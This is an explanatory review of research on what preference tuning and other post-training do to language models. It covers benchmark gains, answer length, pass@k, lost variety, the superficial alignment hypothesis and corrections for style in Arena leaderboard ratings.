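Comparing different preference datasets on the same SFT model comes closer to testing whether the source of the labels matters. Djuhera and colleagues included HelpSteer, a dataset of answers scored by people. It raised the Llama model's average over 14 tests by 0.4 points, while Tülu 3's pairs raised it by 3.9. For a Qwen model, the gains were 0.5 and 3.0 points. But HelpSteer is also much smaller, and Djuhera and colleagues rated more than a third of its prompts as average or poor, so the human labels may not be the reason for its smaller gains.

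The subject of the pairs also matters. Training on code pairs alone raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 57.9% to 70.7%, but lowered its score on school science questions from 55.0% to 45.1% and on HellaSwag from 60.4% to 53.4%. The Qwen model gained as much in code without comparable losses. Increasing the share of prompts on a subject doesn't always improve scores in it. When Ettinger and colleagues added more coding prompts to OLMo 3's mixture, its coding scores fell, probably because the added pairs differed in something other than the quality of the code.

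Developers can also base preference labels on whether an answer is correct. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B Chat to generate many solutions to each training problem, then paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. They trained the model on the pairs with a modified form of DPO, generated new solutions with it and repeated the process. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH.

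The training could only reinforce correct solutions that the model already produced some of the time, because no stronger model supplied any. Preference tuning can therefore greatly raise test scores without any judgement of how an answer reads.

### Does longer working explain the gains?

Preferred answers are often longer, and writing out more steps helps with mathematics. In OLMo 3's original Instruct data, a fifth of the pairs written by the two Qwen models had a preferred answer more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Models trained on such pairs wrote much longer answers. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, but only from the chat and multi-turn parts of the data.

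The filter made answers considerably shorter and lowered scores on MATH and AIME, so some of the gain from unfiltered preference data depended on length. The team accepted the loss because its own testers almost always preferred the shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the model that had started with shorter answers scored higher on most tests. Ettinger and colleagues think it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer in that stage.

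Length probably explains a good part of the Instruct model's remaining gain too. The mathematics pairs still differed in length, and DPO helped most on problems that take many steps. DPO barely changed the IFEval score, where extra working helps little. The model had also just stopped writing long reasoning.

The Think model's gains are harder to explain this way. Its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and SFT had already taught it to write at that length, but DPO added five points on AIME and seven in programming. To tell whether the gains came from longer or better reasoning, researchers would need to compare answers of equal length.

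This kind of extra length affects accuracy as well as presentation. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, accuracy dropped by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on geometry problems.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can help to separate new abilities from greater reliability. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

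pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A test score is the average of this quantity over all the problems. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If four of 16 samples are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 0.45.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and before training a model solves each of them on 30% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 30% to 54%, but the original model does better when both get several attempts at each problem. With three attempts, the original model is expected to solve 66% of the problems and the trained model 60%. With 32 attempts, the original model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model stays at 60%.

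OLMo 3's DPO stage was an exception to this pattern. Ettinger and colleagues plotted pass@k for the 7B Think model on AIME 2024 and 2025, for k up to 32. The DPO checkpoint scored higher than the SFT checkpoint at every k, although its individual answers were more predictable. They conclude that DPO expanded the range of problems the model can solve, rather than only making occasional successes more regular.

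The curves support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A problem that a model solves on 1% of its attempts has only a 28% chance of being solved at least once in 32 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 10%, pass@32 rises to 97%, but Li and Liu's definition would count this only as amplifying a rare success. Making a case for creation would require curves up to several thousand attempts. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so a few of them can move a curve noticeably.

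Tülu 3 offers some evidence of the opposite effect. Djuhera and colleagues used its preference pairs to tune an 8B Llama model, and the model's success rate on HumanEval with one attempt per task rose from 57.9% to 67.2%. Lambert and colleagues allowed their own 8B model ten attempts per task, and its score fell from 86.2% to 83.9% after DPO. Preference tuning could be making models more reliable on a single attempt while narrowing the range of solutions they produce. But the two teams trained and tested their models separately, the drop amounts to about four tasks, and the score of Tülu 3's 405B model with ten attempts rose.

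A similar dispute concerns RLVR. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when both get many attempts, and Wu and colleagues' count of lost and gained problems supported this finding. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found little difference between OLMo 3 models when each got 16 attempts per problem on GSM8K. The base model, the models that had been through SFT and DPO, and six models that the OLMo team had trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model all solved between 94% and 97%. With one attempt, the base model solved 56% and the final Think model 93%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-training improved reliability and left the underlying capability unchanged. However, the test was so easy that it left little room for a new capability to appear.

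### Loss of variety

Repeated attempts help only if they differ. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety each stage of OLMo 3's training removed. They drew 16 answers to each prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, from summaries and stories to code and mathematics. For each answer they computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and they took the average distance between embeddings as the measure of variety. Reasoning traces did not count, only final answers. These are the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety:

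| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The effect of DPO on variety depended on the earlier training. The Think model was trained on reasoning from only two other models, and SFT had already removed most of its variety. The Instruct model had more variety left for DPO to remove. On three mathematics and code tasks, DPO even increased the Think model's variety a little, which is consistent with its better results with repeated attempts on AIME. The six models trained without SFT or DPO kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but they were much less accurate than the Think and Instruct models.

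Some loss of variety is desirable, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. In mathematics, between 57% and 64% of the loss remained, and on IFEval 83%, so on these tasks the tuned models also gave a smaller range of correct answers.

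This narrowing reduces the gain from voting, a common method that takes the most frequent answer from several attempts. On GSM8K, voting over 16 attempts improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference is due to the Think model's high starting accuracy, but among models of equal accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting. For example, two models were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems, but voting added 15 points for one and 7 for the other. The model that gained 15 points had twice as much variety among its correct answers.

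In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories for a prompt amounted to about seven distinct ones, and the tuned models' to fewer than three. An LLM judge still preferred the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. A rater who sees only one story from each model cannot tell how similar each model's stories are to one another.

The measure of variety, similarity between embeddings, also has a weakness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's judgements of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences. It did not correlate significantly with their judgements of form, which depended mainly on lists, headings and length. Karouzos and colleagues used a different embedding model,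 but their figures probably also miss most differences in layout.

Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of content and form to compare OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 at the same training stages. They looked mainly at differences between the two models rather than variety within each. The embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.25 after SFT to 0.17 after DPO and barely changed in the final stage. Sentence-level content and wording also became more alike. But after SFT, the models grew further apart in their use of headings and in their opening and closing phrases. Their content may have converged because both come from the same institute, which reused many of Tülu 3's prompts for OLMo 3.

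## Can an untuned model be made to behave the same way?

If post-training only brings out what a base model can already do, simpler methods should bring it out too. Researchers have tried training on a thousand example answers, writing a careful prompt and changing a single layer of the network, and have compared the results with fully tuned models. Most of these comparisons use models that have been through all of post-training, so they seldom show how much preference tuning contributed.

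### LIMA and the objection to its evidence

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They reasoned that if later training mainly selects a format for knowledge and skills a model already has, a small set of examples should be enough. Of their 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, 200 had answers they wrote themselves, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. SFT on these examples turned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, into the chat model LIMA without preference tuning.

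Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chat models. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model with the same base, trained by SFT on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples. This is good evidence that the quality of SFT examples can matter more than their quantity. The result against DaVinci003 is weak evidence about RLHF, because the two models had different bases.

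None of these comparisons used tasks with known answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that LIMA's tests mostly called for changes in style, and that a win rate on open-ended prompts cannot show what a model can do. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the GSM8K-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it chose the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained copy 0.24% of the time.

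The maths result shows that a model can win nearly every comparison on a task it mostly fails, though the format of the answers may explain part of its lead. GSM8K solutions consist of terse sub-questions and put the final answer after a row of hash signs, which looks odd next to a chatty reply. On questions that required combining two facts, by contrast, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate copy, by 57% to 20%.

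Within weeks of LIMA's release, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that human raters can make the same mistake. They used SFT to train models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

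The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style thoroughly. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, on a second attempt, 83%. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, broad imitation did not improve the base model and sometimes made it worse. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

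The effect of imitation depended on the data. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad collection of conversations lowered the base model's score to 15, while training on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers raised it to 27. Because 6,000 examples can cover only a small share of the facts in the test, the model probably learned to recall facts it already had and to state them briefly. Gudibande and colleagues agree that capabilities come mainly from pre-training. Their experiment supports that view but weakens LIMA's evidence for it, since raters also approved of models whose abilities had not improved.

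### Prompting a base model

A more direct way to test the hypothesis is to leave the base model's parameters unchanged. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how often a base model and its tuned version predict different next tokens. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B, which was tuned with SFT and RLHF, to answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

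The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that organize an answer or set its tone, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals. The base model also ranked first most of the words that carried information, such as a dog breed's name and size figures. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Tokens outside the top three were just as rare in two pairs of models whose tuned version had gone through only SFT, so the pattern is not specific to preference tuning.

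These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are in use. The base model always started from the tuned model's own words, so the measurement shows how well it could continue a good answer but not whether it would have begun one. If agreement were spread evenly over an answer, the base model's first choices would match ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. The percentages also give a word such as "However" the same weight as a digit in a sum.

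Lin and colleagues then tried to get good answers from base models with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three example exchanges before the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. Most of the example answers open by engaging with the question, continue with a numbered list and close with a short summary. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

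| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | SFT and RLHF |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | SFT and RLHF |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | SFT |

An LLM judge thus rated a base model given three examples as highly as its tuned version. The examples demonstrated the style that such judges tend to like, so this is weaker evidence about capability. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, tuned or not, did worse than OpenAI's in maths and coding, and they accept that tuning may still be necessary for those.

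Later models gained more from tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, in which a GPT-4 judge scores a reply to a request and then a reply to a follow-up, each out of 10:

| Model | First reply, URIAL | First reply, tuned | Second reply, URIAL | Second reply, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
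| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted Llama 2 model scored roughly as well as its tuned version, but the prompted Llama 3 and GPT-4 models scored lower than theirs, with the largest gap on the follow-up question. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which explains part of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-reply score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping at some point between 10 and 30.

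They also found that part of URIAL's success came from always picking the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 for its first reply, against 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the base model's answers got much worse, while the tuned model's hardly changed. This fits the idea that tuning makes a model more dependable. A base model gives some probability to many poor continuations, which a user can avoid through careful sampling, whereas a tuned model seldom produces them.

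Zhao and colleagues used the official tuned models, so the gaps reflect everything the developers did after pre-training. They also compared prompting with training by giving a base model the same examples either in the prompt or through SFT. With good examples, the first replies scored almost the same, but SFT led to clearly better second replies. Prompting could therefore replace light SFT for single questions, though neither method used preference data.

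### Recovering the tuned model's own answers

A judge can give two answers the same score even if they have little in common. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, therefore asked whether a base model can write much the same answers as its tuned version. They tested models with 7 billion parameters on open-ended questions, 50 from LIMA's data and 434 on controversial topics. They measured similarity by dividing the number of different word stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Two answers with 100 different stems each score 0.33 if they share 50.

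Two answers from Llama 2 Chat to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34 on the LIMA questions and 0.36 on the controversial ones. With the most effective prompt, the similarity between the base model's answers and the tuned model's was 0.33 on the LIMA questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones. Lake and colleagues conclude that a base model can produce answers about as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's answers are to each other.

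That prompt gave the base model a lot of help, however. It contained the tuned model's answers to similar questions and a GPT-4 summary of the tuned model's answer to the question being asked. The comparison also favours the base model because its figures come from the closest of five attempts, while the tuned model's are averages over pairs of answers. Lake and colleagues argue that a model has any ability that a prompt can consistently evoke. Here, that ability is writing up given points in the tuned model's style. The experiment cannot show that the base model would have chosen those points or known they were correct.

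Their comparison of the answers' content is more informative. Base-model answers often included material that the tuned model left out, but GPT-4 tended to rate those answers as unhelpful. On controversial questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, and its verdict varied between attempts. The tuned model more often presented both sides in a single long answer. Some of the variety that post-training removes from repeated answers therefore reappears within one answer.

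These findings fit the reweighting formula, in which training changes how often a model gives each answer but not which answers it can give. But they concern post-training as a whole and come from questions with no single correct answer.

### What a small intervention leaves out

On tasks with correct answers, a handful of examples falls well short of what longer training achieves. Raghavendra and colleagues applied SFT to base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, using from 100 to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. In every case, performance P grew with the number of examples D approximately as a power law:

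P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. For maths, the law held all the way to the full training set of 7,500 problems, though it must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew. Style and accuracy therefore improved at different speeds under the same training, which is strong evidence against the claim that a few examples teach a model everything that post-training can.

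Better accuracy on a single attempt is weaker evidence that the training created new abilities. It could come from using an existing skill more reliably, as Karouzos and colleagues concluded from OLMo 3's results on GSM8K. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

They also tested whether a model can take in knowledge after pre-training. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Some questions asked about the event directly, and others required one further step, such as naming the father of a singer in the news. One copy of the model first practised multi-step questions about older facts, and the other did not. Both then either trained on the new events or received the relevant event in the prompt:

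| Model | Direct, before | Direct, after training | Direct, with event in prompt | Further step, before | Further step, after training | Further step, with event in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 65% | 49% | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| With practice | 32% | 81% | 86% | 27% | 55% | 71% |

Both copies clearly learned new facts, so post-training can add some knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that practice in reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new facts, but the table gives little support for this. Training on the events raised the direct score by 57 points without practice and by 49 points with it. The practised copy's higher final score came from its higher starting score. The benefit of practice is much clearer when the fact was in the prompt, where practice doubled the gain on the harder questions from 22 points to 44.

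All of this training was SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues leave open whether RLHF would follow the same pattern.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial effects of post-training from the deeper ones. A language model's many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything in Llama 2 except this output layer, then trained it to match the probabilities of the tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. The altered model could choose different words, but it still processed the preceding text as the untuned model did. They call whatever this change recovers of the tuned model's behavior "superficial knowledge".

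The change was enough to remove all toxic and harmful answers in their tests, just as full tuning did. On maths problems from GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which measures how often answers are both true and informative, it recovered only part of the gain:

| Version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
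| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Tuned | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

On average, the new output layer accounted for 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. In one problem, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and worked out the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly added them up to $894. The tuned model wrote similar steps and reached the right total, $694.

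Most of the improvement in this answer came from a change in style, because the opening words led the model to write out its steps. But the last error was a single digit, where the base model would have written an 8 instead of a 6. Lin and colleagues would count that digit as one shifted token among a hundred or so, but whether the whole answer is correct depends on it.

Chen and colleagues compared a base model with one that had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so they cannot say which stage produced the deeper changes. Their way of separating deep changes from shallow ones is also open to question, because a base model may already have a skill that no change to its output layer can bring out.

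### Measuring the shortest route to a score

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis counted how few examples or changed parameters a model needed, while critics pointed to how much accuracy was still missing. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) put both on one scale, the length of a computer program.

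A task in their scheme consists of a range of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of task T at score δ is then

C(T, δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

This is a relative of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A program that solves 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. Now suppose that the program can use a language model whose parameters, θ, do not count towards its length. Its complexity becomes C(T, δ | θ), and the difference

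C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the amount of information about the task that the model contains. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program is enough to reach a high score once it has access to a pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not fix what counts as short or high. They plot the best score they can reach at each length.

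No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so they built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Every program is a Python script together with whatever data it needs, and standard software libraries are free. They built the programs in three ways:

- The program contains a prompt with a few examples, which it places before each question. The model's parameters stay as they are.
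- The program contains training examples. It trains the model on them and then answers the questions.
- The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that alters the model's layers.

The language model itself compressed the prompts and training examples. A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes up one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes up ten, so text the model predicts well takes up few bits. An adapter takes up more because the program has to store every number in it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the smallest standard adapter has 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each.

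Prompts generally scored best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. In the most striking result, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% accuracy on GSM8K. With an empty prompt, the three base models in the experiment solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. The script for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed prompt needed only about 650 bits, less than a typical sentence of plain text.

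Beyond that point, longer programs helped little. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, brought OLMo 3 32B to 78.4%, and the longest programs did not do much better. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised OLMo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the models needed programs of a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores.

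Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these curves to answer the critics. They accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a model can still improve after training on a few examples, but argue that this doesn't contradict the hypothesis once the target score is part of the definition. A model may need very little information to reach 72% but much more to reach 90%. They also tried training only the output layer, as Chen and colleagues did, and got neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what the output layer can reach.

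Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the same method to show what post-training adds, building programs for OLMo 3 7B and SmolLM3 3B, another small open model, at different points in their training. With random parameters, the best program for OLMo 3 7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K problems. After pre-training, the best one solved 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long, and the best score on IFEval required 25 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores, so the necessary length had shrunk by a factor of at least 500 on GSM8K and 2,500 on IFEval.

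For SmolLM3, the change on GSM8K was more extreme. Before post-training, the best program was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model, because it stored a new value for every parameter. In this respect, post-training can fairly be called elicitation, because it did what would otherwise have taken a very long program. But it also raised the highest score reached by any program the team built, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, so the experiment does not show that the pre-trained model already had the whole ability.

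Part of this effect may come from familiarity with the tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. They added translation and a test of logical inference as controls, but published those results only as curves. They also count only the first stage as pre-training, so the difference between the checkpoints seems to include the training between that stage and SFT, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the other post-training stages.

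The program lengths are upper bounds, because a shorter program might exist that nobody has found. Finding one would only strengthen the claim that some tasks need little information. But this uncertainty weakens the comparison of checkpoints, because the pre-trained model may also have a short program for reaching its best score that the three methods missed. In that case, post-training shortened the program by less than it appears.

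A short program can still take a lot of work to find or a long time to run. Finding the maths adapters, for example, took training on up to 395,000 examples. A few pages of code could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but no computer could finish the search. Similarly, a short program could contain a correctness checker and a training loop, run for months, and produce a model that solves problems it practically never solved before. Li and Liu would call that capability creation, because their definition concerns what a model can do within practical limits, whereas task complexity measures how much information it lacks.

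### Changes inside the network

Comparing parameters directly can isolate preference tuning more easily. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Qwen and Llama models with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They then used singular value decomposition to split each adapter into components ordered by size. They call the largest components the head and the rest the tail. Since the two add up to the original adapter, either can be attached to the base model separately.

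In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran DPO twice from the same starting model. One run emphasized tasks requiring quick extraction or calculation, and the other emphasized tasks requiring multi-step reasoning. All the tasks had answers that a program could check. In both runs, the head alone, made up of 16 components per layer, produced most of the visible change, while the tail alone left the model behaving almost as it had before training. When they combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the resulting model behaved more like the one that had supplied the head.

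A compact change can still be more than superficial, since the heads altered how the models solved problems as well as how their answers looked. When Zhang and colleagues restricted training to the head from the start, the model learned something but performed worse than a fully trained one, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The tail therefore seems to matter during learning, even though it has little effect by itself. The main experiments used adapters, which limit the number of components in advance, and the preference pairs came from synthetic data and benchmarks. The same pattern might not appear when developers train every parameter on human judgements.

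Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked instead at whether a model's answers reflect the information inside it. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether they could tell if a person or an AI had written a German text. For each model, he trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. The probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often favored the wrong one.

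Post-training made these answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34 in Laubrock's measurements. This statistic measures how well a judge can tell two categories apart, regardless of any general bias towards one of them. It is zero for guessing and negative for a judge who tends to get things backwards. For an unbiased judge who sees equal numbers of both kinds of text, a fall from 0 to −0.34 would reduce the share of correct verdicts from 50% to about 43%.

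Post-training helped with a different question. Laubrock asked the models whether statements were true, including statements with a "not" in them. Probes could extract the right answer almost perfectly from every model, but several base models didn't use this information when they answered, while their post-trained versions did. This is about as clear a case of elicitation as the research offers, because the probes show that these base models already had the information.

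To find where the change in the authorship answers arose, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and copied internal activity between checkpoints at chosen points in the prompt. The important parameter changes were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the effect was carried by activity at the words after the text, including the question, rather than at the text itself. The models still represented the text in much the same way, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest, but the change extended far below the output layer that Chen and colleagues used to define superficial knowledge.

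A small amount of training data could also determine whether a model's answers were correct or inverted. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, its authorship judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. The chat collection has only 300 messages. Because he cannot publish the German texts, other researchers can fully repeat only the work on true and false statements. For two of the models, he had checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and in both, the change in authorship judgements appeared during SFT, before preference tuning.

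## Human-vote leaderboards and corrections for style

Public leaderboards rank finished chat models by the votes of users who compare two answers. A model can win votes because its answers are correct or because they are pleasant to read. The best-known is Arena, which the research group LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, at first called LMArena. Since 2024, its operators have used statistics to estimate how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

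### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. After the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, the site reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the original design, in which the site pairs models at random and anyone can ask anything. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

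Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, as in a reward model, but with one strength, β, for each chat model instead of a score for each answer. It finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together, so a win over a strong model raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. It then multiplies the strengths by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, to get rating points. On this scale, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) also uses to study a French vote arena, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the time. Since only gaps matter, the operators need a fixed reference point, and LMArena (2025) set the rating of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114.

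The rating gaps between leading models are small. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the ratings of October 22, 2026, when Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1517 points and Qwen3.8-Max was 23rd with 1483. With a lead of 34 points, voters would be expected to prefer the leader's answer about 55% of the time. Even a modest advantage in style could therefore move a model up many places.

Because many models are nearly tied, Arena also publishes a rank spread, which is a model's best and worst possible ranks given the uncertainty in all the ratings. Arena also filters votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that removing repeats of very common prompts cuts about 10% of votes, and that another filter drops conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. But these filters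 do not remove honest votes from people who liked how an answer looked. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's vote arena, warns that some voters may not read both answers and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

### Adding style to the regression

In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which adds four features of the answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

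The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. Each γ measures how strongly votes depend on one of these features and is the same for all models. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, then rescales it so that the coefficients are comparable. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a ratio of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

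The regression can separate a model's strength from the length of its answers because strength is constant and length varies from prompt to prompt. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. It can then estimate how often A would win if the two answers were equally long.

LMSYS fitted the coefficients with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

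| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters most by far. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 points, more than the gap between first and 23rd place in October 2026.

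Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes and A's answers are 1.2 standard deviations longer. The odds that A wins are 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds are 0.405, which equals about 70 rating points. At a coefficient of 0.249, length accounts for 0.30 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.105 equals about 18 points, so the regression predicts that A would win only 52.6% of votes between answers of equal length.

The correction moved some models a long way in the 2024 ranking, where several of them shared sixth place:

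| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

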